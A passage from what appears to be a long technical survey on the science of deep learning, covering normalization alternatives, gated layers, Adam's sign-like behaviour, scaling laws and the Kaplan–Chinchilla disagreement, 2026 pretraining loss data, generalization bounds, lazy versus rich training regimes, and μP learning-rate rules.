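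Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, gives evidence for the overfitting account and against the claim that Dynamic Tanh always helps. In a language model with 64 million weights, Dynamic Tanh lowered the validation loss by 27.3 percent when the training text was only 1 million tokens, but raised it by 18.8 percent at 118 million. Replacing tanh with a harder cutoff gave the same pattern. With the larger amount of text, raising α steadily reduced the increase in loss. Verma also fitted a rule that predicts whether Dynamic Tanh will help from how many activations have reached the flat ends of the curve, but it was right only half the time on model sizes left out of the fitting.

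The penalty can't simply grow with the amount of text, since Zhu and colleagues saw almost none at 200 billion tokens. They had tuned the starting value of α for each language model. From the smallest model to the largest, the best value fell from 0.8 to 0.2 in attention layers and from 0.2 to 0.05 elsewhere. It depended almost entirely on width and hardly at all on depth, and they offer only a guess about why. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) derives a possible reason for the general sensitivity: gradients grow much faster with depth under tanh-like replacements than under layer normalization.

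Theorists have also begun to connect the two kinds of layer. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives Dynamic Tanh from RMSNorm by making a simplification, and also derives another function that handles extreme values more like normalization does. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) phases out normalization layers during training, but treats the final one separately because that layer fixes the scale of the network's output. Bjorck and colleagues had also found the last layer unusually important in their convolutional network.

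Researchers now have a good explanation of why batch normalization works in residual image networks. It predicted how small the multiplier had to be, held up in a control experiment that ruled out a rival explanation, and guided the design of networks that work without batch normalization. Normalization in transformers is less well understood. Researchers know that squashing extreme values can replace it, but they still find the right amount of squashing by tuning.

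The history supports claim (b) for the years when batch normalization spread. By 2018 the 2015 paper had more than 6,000 citations, but the most widely accepted explanation for the method's success was wrong. Later experiments did confirm two effects that Ioffe and Szegedy had described: the method permits higher learning rates and less careful choice of starting weights.

### Gated layers

A transformer alternates attention with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. An ordinary feed-forward layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights, replaces negative values with zero and multiplies by a second matrix. A gated layer adds a third matrix, V:

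output = W₂(f(W₁x) ⊙ Vx)

The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching entries of two lists. If an entry of Vx is 5 and the matching gate value is 0.1, the gate reduces that entry to 0.5.

Noam Shazeer (2020), then at Google, compared several gates in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. A gate adds a third matrix to the layer, so he cut the layer's width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of weights and the amount of calculation the same. He trained each version for 524,288 steps to fill in missing stretches of text and measured the loss on held-out text.

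| Feed-forward layer | Loss |
|---|---|
| No gate, ReLU (negative values become zero) | 1.677 |
| No gate, Swish (a smoother function) | 1.683 |
| Gate with no nonlinear function | 1.648 |
| Gate with ReLU | 1.645 |
| Gate with Swish (SwiGLU) | 1.636 |

In shorter repeated runs, the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.010. Shazeer offered no explanation, writing "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." SwiGLU nonetheless became standard in large language models, so claim (b) fits this component better than any other.

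In his table, Swish without a gate was no better than ReLU, while multiplying two lists with no nonlinear function gave about 70 percent of SwiGLU's improvement. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the multiplication, but the experiment doesn't show why multiplying helps.

The Qwen team at Alibaba tried to answer that question for attention in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025). They compared more than 30 variants, using models with 15 billion weights (of which only some are active for each token) and 1.7 billion weights, and trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. They varied where they placed the gate, whether each attention head had its own, and whether it multiplied or added. Placing the gate directly after attention worked best. In the larger model, this lowered perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, from 6.03 to 5.76, and raised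 the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8 to 60.8. Adding weights through more attention heads or experts helped much less.

The team proposed two reasons why the gate helps. One is that it removes a restriction in attention, which normally applies two matrices in a row to the information it collects. With nothing nonlinear between them, the two matrices can do no more than a single, restricted matrix, and a gate between them removes that limit. This also explains why a gate placed after the second matrix gave almost no benefit.

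The other proposed reason is that the gate blocks irrelevant information. Most gate values were close to zero, and they depended on the current token. When the team used a gate that could not go below 0.5, much of the gain disappeared. Language models are known to direct much of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. Gating cut that token's average share from 46.7 to 4.8 percent.

The restricted gate is a direct test because it keeps the multiplication and removes only the ability to block. The evidence about the first token is less direct, since the change in attention could accompany the better scores without causing them. These reasons also apply to attention and may not explain SwiGLU, which sits in a layer that is already nonlinear. Gates can also cause problems. Verma traced the collapse of some Llama models under Dynamic Tanh to their SwiGLU layers.

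### Adam and the sign of the gradient

Adam keeps a running average of the gradients, m, and another of their squares, v, and moves each weight in proportion to m/√v. If the gradient never changed, this ratio would be 1 or −1. Some researchers therefore suspected that Adam works because it uses little more than the gradient's sign, so every weight moves by about the same amount.

Antonio Orvieto and Robert Gower (2025) tested this idea in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* by training more than 1,300 language models. Signed momentum, the simplest alternative to Adam that fits the theory, averages past gradients and keeps only the sign of the result. With its learning rate, momentum and limit on gradient size carefully tuned, it closed about 96 percent of the gap in perplexity between plain gradient descent and Adam. Adam still performed slightly better and needed roughly a quarter less training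 to reach the same result, so the sign explains much of its advantage but not all of it.

To find the rest, they simplified Adam itself. People usually choose different values of β for the two averages, β₁ for m and β₂ for v. Orvieto and Gower found that making them equal cost almost nothing. A little algebra then shows that v = m² + V, where V is a running estimate of how much the gradient varies around its average. The step becomes

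m/√v = sign(m) / √(1 + V/m²)

Adam with equal settings is signed momentum that takes smaller steps when the gradient varies more relative to its average. If the gradient is perfectly steady, its variance V is zero and the weight takes a full step. The step shrinks to 0.71 of full size if the gradient's standard deviation equals its average, and to 0.32 if the standard deviation is three times the average.

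The formula implies that signed momentum should come closer to Adam as batches grow, because large batches give steadier gradients. This is consistent with an earlier experiment from 2023, in which Kunstner and colleagues trained with the entire dataset in every batch. They found that signed momentum performed much like Adam, while plain gradient descent did much worse.

Like the sweeps that critics call trial and error, the study involved many runs, but each simplified optimizer tested whether Adam could work without one of its parts. Extensive tuning made it unlikely that a bad learning rate had caused a failure. The result also gives practitioners one fewer setting to tune. The algebra shows exactly what Adam calculates, but it doesn't explain why slowing down on noisy gradients leads to a better language model.

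### Finished models and their training

These experiments all intervened in training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) that explanation generally requires such intervention. They say that most researchers examine a finished model and ask why it gave a certain answer, but that it is more scientific to ask why training produced that behaviour. An answer to that question can apply to every model the training procedure produces, while an explanation of one model's weights may not hold even for a model trained with a different random seed.

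Researchers can misjudge a component if they study only the finished network. Some units in image classifiers respond strongly to a single class, and researchers once thought these units could help explain how the networks work. Later work found that they harm performance and are left over from an early stage of training. In another case, researchers noticed that language models suddenly develop an internal representation of sentence structure shortly before they improve at grammar. They then changed when the representation developed and confirmed that it led to the improvement.

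Biderman and colleagues propose three signs of progress: predicting a model's properties before training ends, correcting training as it runs, and designing a procedure to produce a chosen property. They add that success at these tasks is not the same as understanding. Someone can predict by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good design by searching through enough configurations. Such a search led to the successful choice of the error function over tanh.

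They also answer the view that engineering is enough as long as systems keep improving. They accept that current methods work, but say that without theory, failures are unexpected and success at one model size gives limited guidance for the next. The best value of α falls as transformers get larger, which is a small example of the second problem.

The strict version of their thesis is too strong. Zhu and colleagues got the idea for Dynamic Tanh by plotting inputs and outputs in three trained networks, without studying how the curves had developed. But to learn whether the squashing mattered, they had to remove it and retrain.

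## Large sweeps and scaling laws

Zhu and colleagues had to tune Dynamic Tanh separately for each size of language model. Developers who can afford only one full training run of a very large model can't tune it this way, so they train many small models, fit a formula to the results and use it to choose the large model's settings. If claim (d) is right that large experiments add little knowledge, these formulas should fail when developers extrapolate them to large models.

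### Fitting a formula to small runs

A language model's loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well the model predicts the next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it after "I really like". The overall loss is the average over all the tokens. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39.

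Suppose a developer trains three models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and gets losses of 3.00, 2.70 and 2.49. The second drop is 0.7 times the first. If the drops keep shrinking at this rate, the loss approaches a floor of 2.00, and the part above the floor goes from 1.00 to 0.70 to 0.49. A power law describes this pattern:

L = E + k/C^α

Here E is the floor, C is the compute, k is a constant and α is the exponent, about 0.15 in this case. On a graph of log(L − E) against log C, the points lie on a straight line with slope −α. Extending the line gives a predicted loss of 2.34 for the next model.

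The floor matters more the further one extrapolates. A power law without a floor, drawn through the last two points, predicts 2.30 for the next model, close to the prediction with a floor. After five tenfold increases beyond the third model, the prediction is 2.08 with a floor and 1.66 without one.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code by fitting a formula to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. This is good evidence against claim (d), because OpenAI made the prediction before the run was complete. But OpenAI chose which forecast to publish, and outsiders cannot count any that failed.

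### The best size for a given budget

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) made scaling laws famous. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. When data and training time were plentiful, the loss followed a power law in the number of weights with an exponent of 0.076, so doubling the number of weights lowered the loss by about 5 percent. The exponent was 0.095 for the amount of data and 0.050 for compute.

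The network's shape had surprisingly little effect on its loss. A network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. A researcher could not have learned this by testing a few depths on one small network, and the finding saves later researchers a lot of tuning.

A developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a larger model and more text. Training takes about C = 6ND operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best N grows as C^0.73, so ten times the compute means about 5.4 times as many weights but only 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits the advice to favor larger models with leading to very large models such as GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues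 justified this advice by finding that larger models learn more from each token, even though loss falls faster with data than with weights.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights. In one of their three methods, they set nine compute budgets. For each budget, they trained models of several sizes on as much text as it allowed and noted which size had the lowest loss. The best size grew roughly as the square root of the compute budget, so ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as many weights and 3.2 times as much text.

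DeepMind tested the result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The training used about as much compute as that of its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost every task and scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, up from 60.0.

Their third method fitted one formula to all the runs:

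L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term is the loss from having too few weights, and the third is the loss from having too little text. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) later refitted the formula and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With their constants, the two DeepMind models compare as follows.

| Model | Floor | Loss from size | Loss from data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
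| Gopher | 1.82 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Gopher was data-limited, in the terminology of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), because it had more weights than its text could train properly. Minimising the formula at a fixed budget gives N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)), which is C^0.51 with these constants. At Gopher's budget, the best model has about 72 billion weights and is trained on about 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to Chinchilla.

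The table also shows how the earlier advice could go unchallenged for two years. Gopher had four times as many weights as Chinchilla, yet their predicted losses differ by less than 0.03. Because the loss changes little near the best size, a formula can predict the loss very well and still lead to a poor choice of size. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the results departing from their trends at the upper end.

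### Tracing the error

Pearce and Song (2024) traced much of the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues counted weights. A language model has a table, called an embedding, that turns each token in its vocabulary into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding out of their count because their curves then looked much cleaner. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a network with 2 layers and a width of 128 has about 0.4 million weights by their count and another 6.4 million in its embedding. For the network with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the embedding adds only about 5 percent. Between these two networks, the number of weights grows 3,750-fold by their count but only about 230-fold in total.

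Pearce and Song recalculated the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted, leaving out embeddings as the earlier study had and covering the same range of small models. They got an exponent close to the earlier study's 0.73.

Porian and colleagues (2024) reproduced the older law in experiments on two datasets, then corrected one choice at a time. Three corrections brought their results into close agreement with those of Hoffmann and colleagues. They included the network's last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, when counting computation. They shortened the warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises to its full value. They also tuned the optimizer separately for each model size.

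An ordinary setting such as the length of warmup can distort an exponent. Kaplan and colleagues used 3,000 steps of warmup, and most of their runs processed about half a million tokens per step, so warmup took 1.6 billion tokens. At Chinchilla's proportion of 20 tokens per weight, a model with 10 million weights needs only 200 million tokens and would finish training long before its warmup ended. Small models therefore seemed to need more text than they did. This made the estimated best model size too small at low compute, so the best size appeared to grow too steeply with compute.

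Hoffmann and colleagues had instead thought the earlier study went wrong because it didn't match the fall of the learning rate to the length of each run. Porian and colleagues found that careful matching was not essential to the new law. So Hoffmann and colleagues had a better exponent but were wrong about the main reason the old one was off, much as Ioffe and Szegedy were wrong about why batch normalization works.

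The newer study also contained an error. Its third method put the best model size for Gopher's compute budget at about 40 billion weights, while the other two put it above 60 billion. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data points from a published graph and found that the reported formula did not fit them. Margins of error as narrow as those reported would have required more than 600,000 runs. The fitting program had stopped too early, and a proper fit brought the third method's estimate into line with the others.

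A large sweep found the better exponent, and work that took less compute then explained the old one. Pearce and Song relied mainly on algebra, Porian and colleagues ran controlled experiments with fairly small models, and Besiroglu and colleagues trained no models. None derived the exponent from the equations of the network. The episode is evidence against the strong form of claim (d), because the new formula correctly predicted that a smaller model trained on more text would perform better. It also shows that a straight line fitted to many points can have a systematic error that more runs of the same kind would not reveal.

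### Formulas for settings and ceilings

Later sweeps fit formulas to hyperparameters as well as to the loss. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 3,700 language models, using nearly a million GPU hours, to find the best learning rate η and batch size B, measured in tokens:

η = 1.79 N^(−0.713) D^(0.307),  B = 0.58 D^(0.571)

For a model with 1 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, the scaling law gives a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch size of 1.1 million tokens. The loss at the predicted settings was within about 0.1 percent of the lowest loss found by exhaustive search. Anyone with a similar network can start from the predicted values without repeating the sweep.

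The formula's dependence on data is less certain. It raises the learning rate when there is more text, whereas Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues (2024) found that the best rate falls with longer training, roughly as D^(−0.32). Batch size explains part of the conflict. Li and colleagues enlarge the batch as the amount of text grows, while Bjorck and colleagues kept it fixed, and larger batches allow higher rates. Simon and colleagues describe a theoretical rule for optimizers like Adam in which the learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size. With ten times the text, Li and colleagues use a batch 3.7 times as large, for which the rule allows a rate 1.9 times as high. Their formula raises the rate by a factor of 2.0, so the larger batch accounts for nearly all of the increase. For the same increase in text at a fixed batch size, the formula from Bjorck and colleagues cuts the rate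 by about half. The two careful sweeps therefore still disagree about the effect of training length after this adjustment, and the formulas alone give no basis for choosing between them.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted curves to reinforcement learning in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU hours. They measured the share of held-out problems that a model solves, which cannot rise above 100 percent, so they used an S-shaped curve:

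R = R₀ + (Rₘₐₓ − R₀) / (1 + (Cₘᵢd/C)^b)

The score starts at R₀ and approaches the ceiling Rₘₐₓ. It has made half its total gain when compute reaches Cₘᵢd, and b sets how steeply it rises.

The curve measures a recipe's speed and its ceiling separately. Two recipes might both start at 10 percent, with b = 1. The first has a ceiling of 50 percent and gets halfway there from its starting point after 1,000 GPU hours. The second has a ceiling of 60 percent but needs 4,000 hours to get halfway. After 2,000 hours the first leads by 37 percent to 27, but after 50,000 hours the second leads by 56 to 49, so a researcher who ranks them by a short test will pick the one that does worse in a long run.

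Khatri and colleagues found that many details, such as how to average the loss over a batch, mainly affected how fast the model improved. Calculating the last layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling on performance from 52 to 61 percent. One program generates the model's answers and another trains the model on them, and rounding makes the two assign different probabilities to the same words. This gave the researchers reason to expect some benefit from higher precision, but they needed experiments to find out how much.

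"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" fitted a curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run and predicted the second half well. The forecast is useful but covers only a doubling of compute, while OpenAI extrapolated by a factor of 10,000 to predict GPT-4's final loss. A run's performance ceiling is also hard to estimate before its curve has begun to flatten.

### The loss data of 2026

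In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, measured after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposed that developers use this loss as a shared measure of progress. Working for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on the same held-out code from OpenAI in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability a model gave the right token rose by about 2 percent a year before the break and 17 percent a year after it.

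The exact ratio depends on the fit. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as 4 to 10 times. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions other reasons for caution: the held-out sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have made the early trend look too flat, but it would not explain the fall in 2026.

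Under a standard scaling law, if compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss should fall by less each year, because each year removes the same fraction of the loss above the floor. To make the loss fall seven times as fast under the same law, the logarithm of compute must grow at least seven times as fast. If pretraining compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would now have to grow about 16,000-fold a year. If it had been growing by only 50% a year, it would have to grow about 17-fold a year.

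The second case may be closer to what happened at OpenAI. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research and unused computing capacity at once. The user offers this as the default explanation to beat, not an established fact. If this is right, the graph shows when OpenAI applied its improvements, and the research behind them could have advanced steadily.

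The graph doesn't show whether more compute explains the break, because it plots loss against release dates, while a scaling law relates loss to compute. Raschka asks for the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the newer models lay on the old curve, more compute would explain the break. If they lay below it, OpenAI must have improved its data or methods.

Researchers fit a scaling law to one recipe, with its own architecture, data and optimizer, and a better recipe has a lower curve. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured the effect of better recipes at a small scale by pairing yearly training recipes with yearly public datasets from 2019 to 2025. By the end of the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. A curve fitted in 2019 would therefore have badly underestimated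 what the same compute could achieve in 2025.

The floor E looks more like a true limit, since even a perfect predictor can't foresee every word a person writes. But nobody observes the floor directly. Hoffmann and colleagues first estimated it at 1.69, and the refit raised the estimate to 1.82, a change five times as large as the difference in predicted loss between Gopher and Chinchilla. The floor also depends on the text and how one splits it into tokens.

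Even a perfect forecast of the loss would leave out much of what developers want to know. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, he also reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability with almost no change in loss. METR looked at two broad indices of capability and found no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. It suggests that models also differ in how well they use longer answers, which the loss doesn't measure.

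### Kepler, Boyle and the missing theory

Simon and colleagues defend scaling laws by comparing them with the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which scientists also found by measurement and explained only later. A fitted formula can be scientific knowledge before anyone has a theory for it. Kepler's third law, for example, let astronomers calculate a planet's distance from its period decades before Newton derived the law from gravity.

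Scaling laws are less general than Kepler's law, however. Under Kepler's law, a planet's period grows as the 1.5 power of its distance from the Sun, and the same exponent holds for every planet and for the moons of Jupiter. The exponents for neural networks change with the data and perhaps with the optimizer, and the best-known one changed from 0.73 to 0.5 when researchers counted and tuned differently. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly treats a scaling law as a local description rather than a universal theorem.

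Boyle's law is a closer match. Halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure if its temperature and amount stay the same, though the law fails at high pressure. A scaling law likewise holds for a fixed recipe over a limited range. But Boyle's law has the same form for every ordinary gas, so a chemist does not have to refit an exponent for each one.

The list of precedents is also selective, since it includes only formulas that were later explained by a theory. The Titius–Bode rule for the planets' distances from the Sun never was. It put the planet beyond Saturn at 19.6 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and astronomers then discovered Uranus at 19.2. For the next planet it gave 38.8, but Neptune is at 30.1. A regularity can therefore predict one new case correctly without having a deep cause. Scaling laws are based on much more data, which makes a coincidence unlikely, but the range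 in which they hold remains uncertain.

Simon and colleagues say that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents from the data and architecture in realistic settings, but they list several candidate explanations. In one, by Sharma and Kaplan, the network divides the space of possible inputs into small cells and approximates the right answer within each. If the inputs vary in d independent ways, halving the width of the cells requires 2^d times as many cells. If the error is proportional to the square of the cell width, and the loss to the square of the error, the loss falls as N^(−4/d). An exponent of 0.076 would then mean that text varies in about 53 independent ways.

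In another candidate explanation, by Michaud and colleagues, prediction requires many skills, some needed constantly and others very rarely. If a network learns the most common skills first, and the frequency of the kth skill falls as a power of k, the loss from the skills it has not yet learned also follows a power law.

Both accounts produce a straight line on the usual graph, so a better fit to the line can't show which is right. Researchers could distinguish them by changing the number of ways in which the data vary while keeping the frequency of the skills the same, or the reverse, and predicting the new exponent before training. This is difficult with natural text because nobody knows how to measure either quantity without a trained network. Simon and colleagues cite 2026 work by Cagnetta and colleagues as a first step toward predicting exponents from properties of the data.

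## What mathematical theory has predicted

Nobody can yet derive the scaling exponents of realistic networks, but theorists have made other predictions about training that researchers could check. The results bear on claim (c), that analysis would give better or cheaper designs. In 2016 the most developed mathematical theory of learning was about generalization, which is how well a trained network does on examples it has not seen. A simple experiment then showed that the theory's usual tools revealed almost nothing about neural networks.

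### Random labels

Most results in that theory were bounds of this form:

test error ≤ training error + penalty

The penalty shrinks with more training examples and grows with the network's complexity. Theorists measured complexity in several ways. One, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that a type of network can label in every possible way. Another, Rademacher complexity, measures how well that type of network can fit labels chosen by coin toss.

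In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, including Hardt and Recht, replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 images with random ones and trained standard networks on them without changing any settings. The table gives accuracy in percent for training without weight decay or data augmentation.

| Network | Labels | Training images | Test images |
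|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, 1.6 million weights | true | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Inception, 1.6 million weights | random | 100.0 | 9.8 |
| AlexNet, 1.4 million weights | true | 100.0 | 76.1 |
| AlexNet, 1.4 million weights | random | 99.8 | 9.9 |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10 percent accuracy. The networks had memorised 50,000 random labels, which took only a little longer than learning the true ones. A larger network memorised 95 percent of about a million random labels on ImageNet. Networks also fitted images of pure noise.

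If a bound on test error adds to the training error a penalty that depends only on the network and the training method, that penalty is the same for true labels as for random ones. Inception trained on random labels has a training error of zero and a test error of 90 percent, so the penalty must be at least 90 points. For the true labels, the bound therefore guarantees only that the test error is no worse than guessing, although the actual test error was 14 percent. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if training reached only a small, simple part of what the network could represent, the network should have failed to fit the random labels.

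Regularization, which discourages overfitting, did not explain most of Inception's ability to generalize either. The network reached 85.8 percent test accuracy without weight decay or random cropping of the images, and 89.1 percent with them.

Theorists responded with bounds whose penalties depend on the trained weights, for example on how far the weights have moved from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how two leading bounds of this kind changed with the number of training examples, m. They trained a five-layer network on handwritten digits, one image at a time. The test error fell as m^(−0.43), but the bounds grew roughly as m^0.68. Ten times the data cut the error by almost two-thirds and made the bounds nearly five times as large. The bounds scaled better with larger batches.

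Nagarajan and Kolter attributed the problem to uniform convergence, the technique behind nearly all such bounds, which limits the gap between training error and test error for every network in some set at once. They constructed cases in which gradient descent finds networks with a test error of at most ε, while the best possible uniform convergence bound allows a gap of at least 1 − ε. If ε is 1 percent, the bound allows a gap of at least 99 percent. This can happen because a network that is rarely wrong may still get every example wrong in a particular set that could equally well have been the training set, and the bound has to cover that set too.

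The proof holds even if the set contains only networks that gradient descent would produce. But it concerns constructed examples, and it leaves open whether the technique works when training includes weight decay. In *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, LawrenceC, who writes on the forum LessWrong, treats the result as what finally ended this line of work.

### A bound based on file size

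Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that theorists had the right tools for decades and were looking at the wrong ones. He relies on bounds that depend on the particular network that training finds, including this one:

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here h is the trained network, R̂ is its error on n training examples, and R is its expected error on new ones. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. P(h) is the prior probability assigned to h before the data are seen, and it is higher for simple networks. If someone can compress h into a file of C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most about 0.69C.

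With 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits) has a penalty of about 24 points. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels in ten classes must contain about 166,000 bits of information, so its penalty is more than 100 points and the bound guarantees nothing. The bound can therefore distinguish real learning from memorisation, which was the test Zhang and colleagues proposed for any such measure.

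The bound is useful only for extremely compressible networks. Inception's 1.6 million weights normally take about 53 million bits to store. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues, who compressed a network with millions of weights far enough to prove, with 95 percent confidence, that its error on CIFAR-10 is at most 16.6 percent.

He also argues that none of this behaviour is peculiar to neural networks. A polynomial with powers of x up to 150 can fit pure noise exactly. If the fitting procedure penalises high powers more than low ones, the same polynomial will be nearly straight when the data points lie on a line. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method, can fit CIFAR-10 with some of the labels scrambled and still classify new images reasonably well.

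Wilson makes a convincing case that good generalization doesn't contradict the mathematics, but he doesn't explain why training produces compressible networks. In one experiment he cites, researchers drew weights at random until they found a set with low loss, and the resulting networks still generalized competitively. This fits poorly with the popular explanation that noise in gradient descent steers it toward compressible networks. He suggests that simple solutions take up more of the space of possible weights as networks grow, and he calls the reason an open question. A designer can't use the bound to choose a width or learning rate, because calculating it requires first training and compressing the network.

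### Lazy and rich networks

Other theorists stopped looking for guarantees and tried to calculate what training does. This is hopeless for billions of separate weights, but it becomes easier if the layers are infinitely wide, because then only the average behaviour of the units matters. Physicists treat the molecules of a gas in the same way. There are two ways to make a network infinitely wide, and they give very different results.

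Consider a network with one number x as input and n hidden units:

f(x) = (1/nᵃ) Σ vᵢ φ(uᵢx)

The weights uᵢ and vᵢ start as random numbers of typical size 1, and φ is the nonlinear function. The random terms partly cancel, so their sum has a typical size of √n. Setting a = ½ therefore gives an output of about 1, and the usual ways of choosing starting weights have the same effect.

Suppose training has to change the output by 1. All the units can shift in the helpful direction, so their changes add up without cancelling. If each of the n contributions changes by c, the output changes by nc/√n, so c only has to be 1/√n. That is 0.01 for 10,000 units, and it approaches zero as the network gets wider. The features, the numbers the hidden layer computes from an input, stay practically fixed while the output changes. Theorists call this the lazy regime.

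With a = 1, the output changes by nc/n = c, so c must be 1 at any width. The features then change substantially during training, which theorists call the rich regime.

The lazy regime attracted attention first because it is solvable. When the weights θ hardly move from their starting values θ₀, a straight-line approximation is enough:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Training then amounts to linear regression on fixed features. In 2018, Jacot and colleagues showed that a single function, the neural tangent kernel, describes the whole process. Theorists used it to prove that training converges and to predict test error accurately for networks in this regime.

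Most practical networks instead learn new features from the data, so they need fewer examples than the lazy theory predicts, and ordinary networks of modest width have outperformed their lazy equivalents. Simon and colleagues mention one likely exception, fine-tuning a language model that has already learned its features.

They also reproduce a 2019 experiment by Chizat and colleagues that moves one network between the regimes. A network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate a network with three. When the researchers multiplied its output by 0.1, the units' weights grew and turned toward the three target directions. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. Both regimes can therefore occur in networks of finite width, and a researcher can choose between them by changing the output multiplier.

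### Learning rates for wider networks

Theorists first worked out the rich limit for networks with a single hidden layer, and in 2021 Yang and Hu extended it to networks of any depth. This led to the theory's main practical success, the maximal update parameterization (μP), a set of rules for how each layer's starting weights and learning rate should change with width. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang et al., 2022) derived the rules for Adam and tested them on large networks.

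A short calculation gives the most important rule. A unit in a hidden layer multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds the results. Suppose the inputs have a typical size of 1. The starting weights are random and have a size of about 1/√n, so the products partly cancel and the sum also has a typical size of about 1.

Adam then takes a step that changes every weight by about the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. The direction of each change depends on the sign of the input, because the gradient for a weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies. If a larger sum would reduce the loss, weights with positive inputs increase and those with negative inputs decrease. Each change raises the sum, so none cancel and the total change is about ηn. To keep this total the same at every width n, η has to be proportional to 1/n.

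For example, a learning rate of 0.004 changes the sum in a single step by about 1 at width 256 and by about 16 at width 4,096. Dividing the rate by 16, to 0.00025, brings the change at width 4,096 back to about 1.

The rules are different for other layers. The first layer's learning rate can stay the same as the network gets wider, because the number of pixels in an image doesn't change and so the layer's sums don't get longer. The output weights have to start smaller than usual to keep a wide network rich rather than lazy.

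| Weights | Variance at the start | Learning rate with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | same at every width | same at every width |
| Hidden layers | proportional to 1/width | proportional to 1/width |
| Output layer | proportional to 1/width² | proportional to 1/width |

μP also changes attention, which compares two lists of d numbers by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Designers usually divide the sum by √d, which is right if the products partly cancel, as random positive and negative numbers would. During training the two lists become correlated, so the sum grows in proportion to d, and μP divides by d instead.

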